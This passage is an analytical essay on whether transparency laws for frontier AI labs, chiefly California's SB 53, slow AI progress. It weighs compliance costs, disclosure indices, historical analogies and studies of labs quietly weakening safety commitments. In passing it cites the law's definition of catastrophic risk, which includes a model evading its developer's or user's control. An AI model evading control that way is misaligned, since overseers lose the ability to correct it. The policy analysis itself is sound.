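# Transparency requirements on frontier AI labs and the pace of AI progress

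## The claim and what would count as evidence

Transparency requirements for frontier AI are laws that require the companies building the most capable AI models to disclose how they test those models, how they manage severe risks and what goes wrong. California passed the first such American law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York, Illinois and the European Union now have their own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the United States and abroad, on making developers publish their safety plans. Supporters say these laws do not affect the pace of AI development, while critics say they will slow it.

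Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a proposal from the company that makes the Claude models, puts the supporters' claim most plainly when it says that regulation of this kind "should not impede AI innovation". That is a design aim, which is weaker than a finding that a given law meets it. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told California legislators that a draft of SB 53 "risks stifling the development of frontier models in California". In New York, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that one industry campaign group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in the state in 2025.

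Both camps tend to conflate how much compliance costs, who pays for it, and whether it slows progress. But a law could cost a rich company millions of dollars without delaying any training runs, or cost very little and still keep a small rival out of the field.

### Who the laws cover and what they ask for

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. Because capability is hard to define in a statute, legislators use computing power as a proxy. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, and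 a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Office of Representative Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill from July 2026, uses the same computing threshold.

Much of the case for light-touch regulation rests on these coverage thresholds being narrow. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies under SB 53 at roughly five to eight. But the compute threshold is fixed, and models have begun to cross it. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, notes that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when the Biden administration first used the figure in 2023. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue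 test will exempt many of their developers from the heaviest duties, but not from all duties.

Four duties recur, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes how California divides them. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and reduce severe risks. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, which developers often call a system card, before deploying a new frontier model. The report gives the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarizes the risk tests. Developers must also send an incident report to a state office within 15 days of discovering a defined safety event, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Whistleblower protection forbids them to retaliate against staff who report catastrophic risks. The official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that incident reports are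 exempt from the state's public records law, and developers may also redact trade secrets from what they publish.

### Where disclosure ends and prescription begins

A prescriptive rule sets out what a developer must do or may not release. The usual examples are licences, compulsory audits and release bans. California came close to adopting several such rules in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required safety protocols before training began, third-party audits and a working shutdown capability, and would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The committee called the bill's successor, SB 53, a "light-touch approach". SB 1047 would have required a developer to have a shutdown capability, whereas the committee's 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have required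 a developer only to disclose whether it had one.

A transparency law can also constrain how a developer acts. California's law requires a large developer to write, implement and publish its framework, and the duty to implement it lets the state enforce the commitments in it. If a company writes that it will test every model for a month, the month becomes binding, even though the company chose it.

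Draft bills also mix the two kinds of rule, so a bill's critics may be objecting to either or both. The Business Software Alliance criticized a version of SB 53 that required audits from 2030, a requirement legislators later removed. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a joint letter from trade and policy groups against New York's RAISE Act, objected mainly to annual audits and the possibility that models would need approval before release. These are objections to prescription. The Alliance's complaints about publishing safety plans and short reporting deadlines concern disclosure, and they still apply to the bill without the audits.

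Some supporters of disclosure now want stronger rules. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and asked for government power to block dangerous deployments. In November its chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that AI development should slow down enough to be safe and proposing compulsory outside testing and a limit on how quickly companies may use new models to build their successors. People who hold that view would consider it a defect if a transparency law had no effect on pace, while others would consider it an advantage, but whether disclosure slows AI is a factual question that doesn't depend on these preferences.

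### What "slowing progress" can mean

At least five different things go by this name:

- Training runs start or finish later, so that a given capability exists later than it would have.
- Public releases come later, though the models themselves exist on time.
- Companies spend less on research, because compliance takes the money or because research pays less.
- Fewer firms work at the frontier.
- Ideas spread more slowly between firms, for example because companies publish less about their methods.

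The Business Software Alliance's warning doesn't exactly fit any of these. The group was worried about development leaving California "even as those models continue to be developed elsewhere". That would hurt the state but might not change the worldwide pace of AI progress.

A release delay is the easiest of these effects to observe and the easiest to misread, because it can delay customers' access without slowing capabilities progress. Suppose a lab finishes a model on 1 March but holds it back until 15 March because the transparency report is not ready. Customers wait two weeks, but the next training run, which began in February on other chips, still ends on schedule. The lab's own researchers can use the finished model throughout, since the report is due before deployment to outsiders. The delay could slow progress if, for example, sales of the current model paid for the next model's chips,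 or if the people writing the report were also running the training.

Modelling of longer delays also suggests that where a delay falls in the research process can matter more than how many days it lasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled two measures that Anthropic had announced. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continued, pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research, throughout the period in which AI takes over that research, delayed its full automation by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates have wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day figure is somewhat low. Neither measure is a disclosure requirement.

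### How disclosure could slow a lab, or help it

Critics and researchers have suggested several routes by which a duty to disclose could hold a developer back:

- Staff who write frameworks, reports and incident notices are not improving models in those hours, and the Business Software Alliance adds that incident deadlines fall just when the same people are busy with the incident.
- A finished model may have to wait for its documents.
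- Publication carries a proprietary cost if it tells rivals something useful, which lowers the return on the research behind it.
- Disclosure can create legal exposure, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues of AB 2013, a California law on training data under which a full answer may invite copyright or privacy claims.
- A company that must publish what its tests find has a reason to run fewer tests, and so may learn less about its own model.
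- A smaller firm may decide against entering the field, or may keep its models just below the coverage threshold.

Transparency requirements could also speed up progress. Published test methods save other labs the work of inventing their own. Customers and governments may adopt AI sooner if they can see how its makers manage the risks. And disclosure may prevent accidents; as Anthropic put it, "a single catastrophic failure could halt progress for decades".

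Critics also fear that disclosure is the first step towards heavier rules. In its 2025 proposal, Anthropic presented something close to this as a merit, since published frameworks would help policymakers decide whether further regulation was warranted. Any slowing would then come from the later rules, which the transparency requirement had made more likely. Within a year the company went from supporting disclosure to supporting blocking powers, which fits this pattern, although the reason it gave was the speed of AI progress, not anything the disclosures had revealed.

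### The counterfactual, and a ranking of evidence

All of these routes are plausible, but that is little evidence of how large their effects are. Measuring a law's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had all adopted safety frameworks before any American law required one, so they would have spent most of the hours they now spend on frameworks anyway, and only the extra hours are an effect of the law. This could change if, for example, competition would have led some of them to stop publishing in 2027. The law would then be responsible for all of those companies' work on frameworks from that year on.

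Comparison groups are also scarce. Brookings expects companies to follow one set of safety practices across the country, so comparing a lab in California with one in Texas would show little. There are few labs, too, which makes small changes in pace hard to detect. Suppose five labs each release six models a year, about 60 days apart, and the gaps vary with a standard deviation of 20 days. The average of a year's 30 gaps then has a standard error of about 3.7 days, and the difference between two years' averages has a standard error of about 5.2 days. A shift of less than roughly ten days could not be distinguished from chance, even if nothing else changed between the two years. In practice, much else in AI would change too. So seeing no slowdown after a law takes effect is only weak evidence that the law had no effect, and at best rules out a large one.

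The evidence in the debate can be ranked roughly, with assertion at the bottom. For example, a California State Senate press release on SB 53 quotes the head of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, as saying that "smart guardrails don't slow innovation—they supercharge it". The trade groups' statements that the laws will stifle development are about as weak, except where the groups name a mechanism that someone could check.

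Analogies to other regulated industries are stronger evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that Newsom commissioned after his veto, observe that seat-belt laws did not make American carmakers less competitive and that builders put up houses every day under strict codes. They count historical cases as evidence because the science of AI is immature, and they acknowledge differences, including that a state can contain a building code within its borders but cannot do the same with software. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a regulatory programme in finance whose participating firms saw their funding rise by 15 percent, and a meta-analysis of 58 studies in which environmental rules tended to promote innovation. Such cases refute the idea that regulation always hinders innovation. But prescriptive rules such as seat-belt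 laws and building codes, and a programme that firms take part in, both differ from a duty to publish test results.

A cost estimate deals with the actual law. It might multiply the burden hours, the staff time that a reporting duty takes, by a wage. This gives the cost and perhaps shows who pays it. To judge the effect on pace, one also needs to know whether those hours came from people whose work limited how soon the next model could be finished.

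A before-and-after comparison at least measures the disputed outcome, such as release dates or research spending. But it can't separate the law's effects from those of other events in the same months, and it misses any changes companies made early because they expected the law.

The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a rule applies to some firms but not to similar ones, for reasons unrelated to how fast they were going to innovate. The exempt firms then indicate what would have happened without the rule. Economists have used the size thresholds in European accounting rules and the earlier publication of US patent applications in this way. These studies are strong on cause and effect, but applying them to AI is again an argument by analogy, and requires showing that a mid-sized manufacturer or a patent applicant resembles a frontier lab in the respects that matter. California's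 $500 million revenue threshold could in principle allow a test within AI, by comparing developers just above it with those just below, but there are almost none to compare, because perhaps eight companies exceed the threshold and most of those are far above it.

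## The California expert report and Anthropic's proposal: why disclosure is said to cost little

No natural experiment on AI disclosure exists yet, so the claim that it costs little rests mostly on reasoning about how labs work. Two documents from the summer of 2025 set that reasoning out most fully. Bommasani and colleagues published the California Report in June, and Anthropic proposed its transparency framework three weeks later. Neither presents a formal argument, but together they supply five premises:

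1. Developers already produce much of the information that a law would make them publish.
2. The industry could become more open without giving up innovation.
3. Rivals already know some of this information, and publishing what they know gives nothing away.
4. Duties that leave the method to the developer age better than fixed technical standards.
5. Small firms are exempt.

If all five hold, disclosure duties should take developers little time or money and leave the pace of their work roughly unchanged. Neither document estimates the hours or the money. Anthropic would be one of the covered developers, so it is well placed to judge the burden, but it already publishes much of this material and would have less new work to do than some of its rivals.

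### What labs know and what they publish

A developer that tests a model before release already has the results, so Bommasani and colleagues infer that publishing them costs considerably less than it would if the company had to run the tests from scratch. They add that a state can lower the remaining cost by building a decent reporting interface, not asking for the same information twice, and asking only for information that somebody can act on.

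Incident reports fit this premise less well, because nobody writes them until something goes wrong. The argument for them is that the work is only occasional, and that a state can ask for more paperwork when the event is more severe. But the system can be expensive for the government to run. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the American cybersecurity agency would need billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review compulsory reports of cyber incidents. That scheme covers all critical infrastructure, so an AI scheme for a handful of labs would cost far less.

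The most useful check on the first premise is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies each year. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risk tests; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer independently, agreeing 89.4 percent of the time, and companies could then contest the result.

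The average score was 40.69 out of 100, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The team's summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), emphasizes the fall in its headline, but the 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made several stricter. The list of companies also changed, and only seven wrote their own reports, down from 14. This matters because self-prepared reports scored about twice as high as the others.

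Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025. Some of this decline is probably real, because a few companies stopped disclosing specific facts. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave the size of its training data, but neither disclosed this information in 2025.

A company can score zero on an indicator because it knows the answer and keeps it private, or because no answer exists. For many indicators the company clearly knows. Every developer has some idea of what its flagship model cost to build, but only IBM and Writer, a firm that sells AI to businesses, published a figure. When companies wrote their own reports in 2024, they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Even a long system card can omit the detail an indicator requires. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*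 quotes the Claude 4 system card as listing data from consenting users among its training sources, but gives Anthropic no point on the question of which products supplied most of that data.

The Index can't show whether the first premise holds for risk tests, which matter most to the safety laws. Only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. The other nine may have tested without publishing the results, in which case the premise holds for them. Or they may have done little testing, in which case a law that leads them to test would create real work. Anthropic itself noted in March 2025 that not every frontier company had a safety policy or documented its tests.

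Labs also have to do work before they can publish information they already have. Wan and colleagues gave companies four weeks to prepare their reports, with up to two more on request, so that they could gather answers from different teams and vet them for release. One company declined to take part because its team was too busy. After the first round of scoring, companies clarified or corrected their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators. This is at best a hint about the burden of a safety law, because most of the 100 questions go well beyond what such a law requires and nobody recorded the hours. But it suggests that collecting and vetting information takes weeks of somebody's attention even when the facts already exist.

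### Openness without a trade-off

Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with privacy, security, trade secrets and innovation. But they argue that the AI industry is "not at the Pareto frontier", the point at which getting more of one good thing means giving up some of another. Because the technology and its norms are immature, they believe companies could disclose more with little or no harm to the other goals. They attach conditions, for example that a developer should warn those who can fix a specific vulnerability before describing it in public, and that it may be better to give sensitive commercial information to the government alone.

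They offer this as a belief, and the wide spread of scores in the Index gives it some support. Wan and colleagues conclude from the spread that openness depends mainly on how much priority a company gives it, since nothing in the market stops a company from scoring very high. (Bommasani helps to lead the Index as well, so the two sources aren't independent.)

IBM is a poor guide to what a frontier lab could do, though. It said the model that earned it a score of 95 cost about $10 million in total, and it sells to businesses that want to know where their software comes from. A lab spending far more on a single training run may lose more by describing it.

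A better comparison is between Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete directly. Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35, and OpenAI satisfied only two indicators that Anthropic did not, so Anthropic satisfied 13 that OpenAI did not. Anthropic was one of the fastest-growing technology companies in the world at the time, so disclosing those 13 things can't have hurt it badly. It may still have hurt it somewhat, since nobody knows how Anthropic would have done had it kept them private.

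Companies also seem to have been able to disclose information about their security with little difficulty. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both were among the eight companies that described how they protect their models from theft.

Still, the second premise is only that some improvements involve no trade-off. A legislature has to find them, and it could easily impose a duty that does involve one, because the burden of a duty depends on what it covers.

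The third premise has the same limitation. Bommasani and colleagues say that disclosing what competitors already know does a developer little harm, which is close to true by definition, but they don't estimate how much competitors know. Companies say that some of the information they are asked to disclose is still secret. Anthropic described the answers to 27 of the Index's 100 indicators as proprietary. Google said that outsiders could combine its computing figures with a model's size, its design and a summary of its training data to help reverse-engineer its approach. Companies have an obvious interest in making these claims, and outsiders can't check them, but Google's account of how separate facts could be combined is plausible.

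These objections mostly concern training data, computing power, model design and cost, not the frameworks and test summaries that SB 53 requires. Rivals can learn something about what a model can do from a published test result, but the result comes out with the model, and by then they can test the model themselves. So the premise looks reasonable for safety disclosures at release. It is much weaker for laws on training data, such as California's AB 2013. The best evidence on whether compulsory publication helps rivals in general comes from patents.

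### Flexible duties and small firms

Anthropic argues that duties should be flexible because evaluation methods go out of date within months. A law that fixed today's tests would soon require labs to run obsolete tests in addition to the ones they thought useful. Anthropic therefore wanted each developer to write its own framework, subject to minimum standards that could change as practice improved.

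The history of Anthropic's own framework suggests that practice does change quickly. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The second came almost 13 months after the first, but the five issued in 2026 came 27 to 43 days apart, which is more often than legislatures typically amend a statute. The version numbers don't show how much changed each time, and some revisions may have been small.

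This supports the claim that disclosure costs less than meeting a fixed standard, but it doesn't show that disclosure costs little. Part of the saving comes from letting the developer decide how much to promise. A pure disclosure law lets a lab lower its compliance costs by weakening its framework, as long as it publishes the change.

Anthropic proposed exempting small firms and gave examples of possible cutoffs: annual revenue of about $100 million, or annual spending of about $1 billion on research or capital. Bommasani and colleagues agree that rules shouldn't burden start-ups or favour incumbents, but they caution against generic thresholds based on company size. They point to the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer of an influential model, and note that even OpenAI and Anthropic could look small by number of employees. A size threshold might also cover a huge company in another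 industry that is only experimenting with AI.

The exemption matters less for the pace of AI than its supporters imply. Most exempt firms aren't training the most capable models, and the large labs that are must still comply. If disclosure slowed those labs, the exemption would not prevent frontier progress from slowing. It does help keep the field open to newcomers, which could affect the pace in the longer run.

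### If labs already do this, what would a law change?

If labs already do everything a law requires, as the first premise holds, the law adds little burden but also changes little. For it to change a lot, someone would have to do something new, which adds to the burden. Supporters who promise large benefits with almost no burden seem to be claiming both that labs already comply and that the law would change a lot.

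Saying that labs "already do this" can mean that they run safety tests or that they also publish the results, and the cost of a disclosure law depends partly on which is true. Suppose a lab has tested whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon but hasn't published the result. Publishing it might take a few days of editing and legal review, and may also expose proprietary information or create legal risk, but it would tell outsiders something they couldn't otherwise learn. If the result is already on the lab's website, the law adds no cost and changes nothing for now. If the lab never ran the test, a law that leads it to do so may bring a large benefit, but the lab has to pay for the test.

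Anthropic instead replies that voluntary disclosures can disappear, and that a law would stop labs from withdrawing them "in the future as models become more powerful". On this view, the law can be valuable even if it changes nothing in its first year.

The Index shows that the risk is real. Wan and colleagues link several of the withdrawals they found to the field's shift from research to commerce, and that commercial pressure is unlikely to go away. Many of the lost disclosures were about data and hardware, and a safety law wouldn't have protected them. A few were more closely related to safety. Meta described which behaviours it permitted and prohibited in Llama 2, but not in Llama 4. OpenAI documented much less about how it enforces its usage policy for o3 than it had for GPT-4.

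I think this reply works, but it weakens the claim that disclosure is a small burden. A lab would withdraw a disclosure because publishing it had become expensive, embarrassing or useful to competitors, so the law would start to constrain the lab just when complying had become a real burden. The lab's largest rivals would be under the same duty, which would reduce that burden because complying wouldn't put the lab behind them. It could still fall behind a competitor the law doesn't cover.

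A law that only requires what the most open labs already do adds very little work for them, while a lab that has published almost nothing has to build the whole process. Most of the benefit would also come from labs that have published little, so the extra work tends to fall where the law is most useful.

### Tobacco, oil, pesticides, houses and cars

Bommasani and colleagues also argue from history. In two of their cases, companies hid what they knew, and in three others, industries did well under regulation. Very little of this is direct evidence about whether disclosure slows innovation.

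| Case | What the government required | Does it concern disclosure? | Evidence on innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | A one-line health warning on cigarette packs, from 1966 | Yes | None |
| Fossil fuels | No disclosure rule; companies played down their own climate research | Yes, but only its absence | None |
| Pesticides | Safety evaluation, with conditional approvals and emergency exemptions | Barely | None; the case cites farm income |
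| Building codes | Detailed construction standards | No | None; builders still put up homes |
| Seat belts | Belts in all new cars, from 1968 | No | A statement that carmakers stayed competitive, without figures |

Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that openness about safety can protect a company from lawsuits later. Cigarette companies had research confirming that smoking was harmful, but campaigned to make the science look unsettled. In 1998 the four largest settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, owing an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

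That may be right for a company whose practices are sound, but the case also gives lawyers a reason to worry about disclosure. The lawsuits exposed what the companies knew, which did lasting damage to their reputations. That adds to labs' incentive to run fewer tests. The sums also reflect the harm cigarettes did, not only the harm of hiding it.

The oil case is similar. Researchers at ExxonMobil forecast global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that independent risk assessment could have rewarded companies that innovated responsibly, but no government imposed it at the time, so this is a guess. Their economic figures, which don't concern disclosure, come from the Stern Review, a British study that compared the cost of cutting emissions (about 1 percent of world output a year) with the cost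 of not cutting them (5 percent or more).

The evidence that pesticide regulation succeeded is that Californian farms took in $59.4 billion in 2023, which shows that a regulated industry's customers can prosper. Judging the effect on innovation would require knowing how many new pesticides companies developed and how many they would have developed under lighter rules. The building code and seat belt examples have the same problem.

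Non-prescription medicines, mentioned only briefly, are a closer match. Their makers must give accurate information and warn of misuse, and the industry is large and profitable. But the medicines must also meet quality standards, so the example combines disclosure with rules about the product itself. Again, there are no figures on innovation.

These examples work best as an argument from the harder case to the easier one. If carmakers, builders and pesticide companies could cope with rules about what they make, AI labs can surely cope with rules about what they publish. I find this fairly convincing against the claim that transparency laws will stifle the industry, but much less useful for judging smaller effects. A two-month delay would be hard to see in the history of the car industry, but it might matter in AI, where Bommasani and colleagues say that change is many times faster. Some of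 the more than 60 people and organizations who commented on the draft also complained that the cases were mostly policy successes and suggested others. If the examples were chosen from industries that flourished under regulation, they will show regulation and growth together whether or not that is typical.

### Anthropic's request for audits and blocking powers

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for much more than transparency. Its chief executive, Amodei, wrote that early policy actions were at least a year behind the technology, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted binding regulation comparable to the rules for cars, aeroplanes and drugs. The company's detailed proposal, *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), would keep the existing disclosure duties and add to them.

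Developers would have to publish a report on their overall risks at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to start engaging an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports, have access to the most capable models, and publish a review. A government agency could seek fines, stop a developer from deploying further models, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

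Anthropic suggested several ways to limit that power, such as requiring the agency to go to court or allowing it to act only on listed violations rather than on its own view of the risk. The company acknowledged that a mature industry of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist.

Anthropic has changed its view of what transparency can achieve, but it hasn't withdrawn the earlier claim about cost. It says that disclosure is no longer enough, not that it turned out to be expensive or slow. Publishing test results can be cheap and still fail to stop a dangerous release.

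But the 2026 package would burden companies more than the 2025 one. A half-yearly risk report takes more work than a framework that a company updates when it chooses, particularly as Anthropic wants outsiders to be able to follow most of the reasoning. The report would also cover any internally used models that are substantially riskier than the public ones. Rivals can't test those models, so describing them could give away more than a system card does. Anthropic has also become more cautious in what it says about innovation. In 2025 it wrote that regulation "should not impede" innovation, while in the new framework it writes of "preserving the conditions for continued innovation".

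Under this version of the proposal, the new enforcement powers could also delay the release of a safe model because of a late document. Failing to complete and publish the required system cards, risk reports or evaluations is a listed violation, and one possible remedy is a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the failure.

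## California's SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its first year is the closest thing yet to a test of whether disclosure duties burden frontier developers much. The law mostly specifies what a company must write down, who gets to read it and by when, and places few limits on how the company may build or use a model. The burden therefore depends on the details of the disclosure requirements.

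### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer's framework has to cover ten topics, according to the text of the law on GovBuddy, a bill-tracking site. They include how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

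The law sets no minimum standard on any of the ten topics. Developers only have to say "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A developer must review its framework once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. That seems to allow a developer to change a rule, release a model under the new rule the same day, and publish the change and its justification a few weeks later.

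Smaller frontier developers must include seven facts in a transparency report, most of which would normally appear on a product page: a web address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps taken to follow their framework. A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

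A company can publish its report when it releases a model, so the law imposes no waiting period. Giving outsiders a model mainly for testing doesn't count as a release. A substantially modified model needs a new report, but each company's framework sets out how it decides which changes are substantial, so labs have some control over how often they must report. Labs that redact trade secrets or security details must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

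### What goes only to the state

Large developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of models they use internally and send a summary to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state keeps these summaries confidential.

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the law doesn't specify what a summary must contain. They propose that labs report, for example, what share of internal computing goes to these models, how long the models work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They acknowledge that figures on computing could tip off rivals to a new training run well before release, and that difficult benchmarks are expensive to run often. Disclosing a large shift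 of computing towards internal research could also lead competitors to speed up their own research, in which case disclosure would make AI progress faster.

SB 53 avoids most of these problems because rivals never see the summaries and a lab can decide how much detail to include. The same confidentiality and discretion make it hard for outsiders to judge how much work the summaries take. A lab that already assesses its internal models might need to write only a few pages each quarter.

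Incident reports are short as well. The developer gives the date, explains why the event qualifies, describes it briefly, and says whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more after meeting the 15-day deadline can amend its report, which partly addresses the Business Software Alliance's complaint about deadlines. In urgent cases, which have a 24-hour deadline, the developer can notify the police or another suitable authority.

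The law also limits duplicate rules. If the Office of Emergency Services recognizes a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, a developer can follow that rule instead. California cities and counties may not add their own catastrophic-risk rules.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

The new whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law, or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal or other reprisal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and brief officers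 and directors every quarter.

Critics wanted wider whistleblower protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments weakened safeguards and narrowed eligibility, for instance by excluding contractors. The new duties therefore change nothing for most lab staff, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to them.

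A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and nothing in the law lets the state stop a model's release. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, though some of the duties apply to them. For a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue test, one maximum penalty would be 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and the share would be far smaller for the biggest labs.

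### What California left out

SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed, would have imposed requirements at stages where they could delay a model. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. According to the digest on LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. The committee's September 2025 comparison is the source for most of the other differences.

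| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety protocols, cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the model down | No duty |
| Before release | Assess the model, apply reasonable safeguards, and hold it back if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report by the day of release |
| Audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
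| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, rising to 30 percent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Keeping coverage up to date | A new state board could change which models the law covered | A state department recommends changes to the legislature |
| Cloud providers | Check whether customers intend to train a covered model | No duty |

The pre-training protocols and the release ban were the most likely to affect pace, because a developer would have had to comply with them before training or releasing a model. An audit, by contrast, can proceed while the lab works on something else. The penalties were also much larger. If the computing for one training run cost $100 million, the penalty for a first offence could have been up to $10 million.

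In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom said that by targeting only the largest models the bill might miss smaller, equally dangerous ones, "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large system. SB 53 still targets the largest models, but it drops those standards.

Legislators then weakened SB 53 during the summer of 2025, which the committee says they did to address opponents' concerns. They dropped audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made reports on internal use confidential. A July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that the earlier draft also would have required developers to disclose more detail, such as how much access outside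 testers had received and why a developer had decided to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The bill became tougher in only a few places. For example, the threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July draft to 50 in the final version.

SB 53 may be cheap to comply with partly because its opponents negotiated the expensive requirements out of it. A smooth first year is evidence about this narrow law, but much weaker evidence about a disclosure law that requires audits or detailed reports.

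### Frameworks in the first year

The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and that the problem was their uneven quality. The law seems to have led some companies to write more new material than others. OpenAI relied on its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in 2023. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy.

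Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found that Anthropic's compliance document went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Its changelog describes all four, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the descriptions. Anthropic therefore has a second framework to maintain alongside its older policy, though it's unclear how much of the new one repeats the old or how long each version took to write.

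Zhu's main subject is whether developers tell readers what they change. The study collected every public version of the frameworks of twelve developers, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, and counted a change as material if it altered one of six things: the scope of a commitment, its trigger, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Zhu then checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn of each change. The strict and lenient measures are

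- strict rate = (unmentioned changes + partly mentioned changes) / all material changes
- lenient rate = unmentioned changes / all material changes

Companies clearly announced about 36 percent of material changes, mentioned another 34 percent without making clear what had changed or in which direction, and did not mention the remaining 30 percent, which is the lenient rate. The strict rate also counts the unclear mentions and was 64 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 59 to 69. Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies were less open about these changes. By the strict measure, they were silent on 70 percent of them, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

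The coding has some weaknesses. A Claude model did the first pass, no human coded independently of Zhu, and under Zhu's rules, a commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weakened. Three repeat runs by the same model agreed closely with each other on which changes were material, but the model could have made the same mistakes each time.

SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list what changed. Zhu argues that it should require a list. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up copy of each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and software can produce one in minutes. The revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 materially changed only five of 61 commitments, and the mark-up showed all five. Labs could be more open in this way with almost no extra time, as Bommasani and colleagues believed possible. Apart from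 the time involved, some labs may not want readers to see how often they weaken a commitment.

### No documented delay

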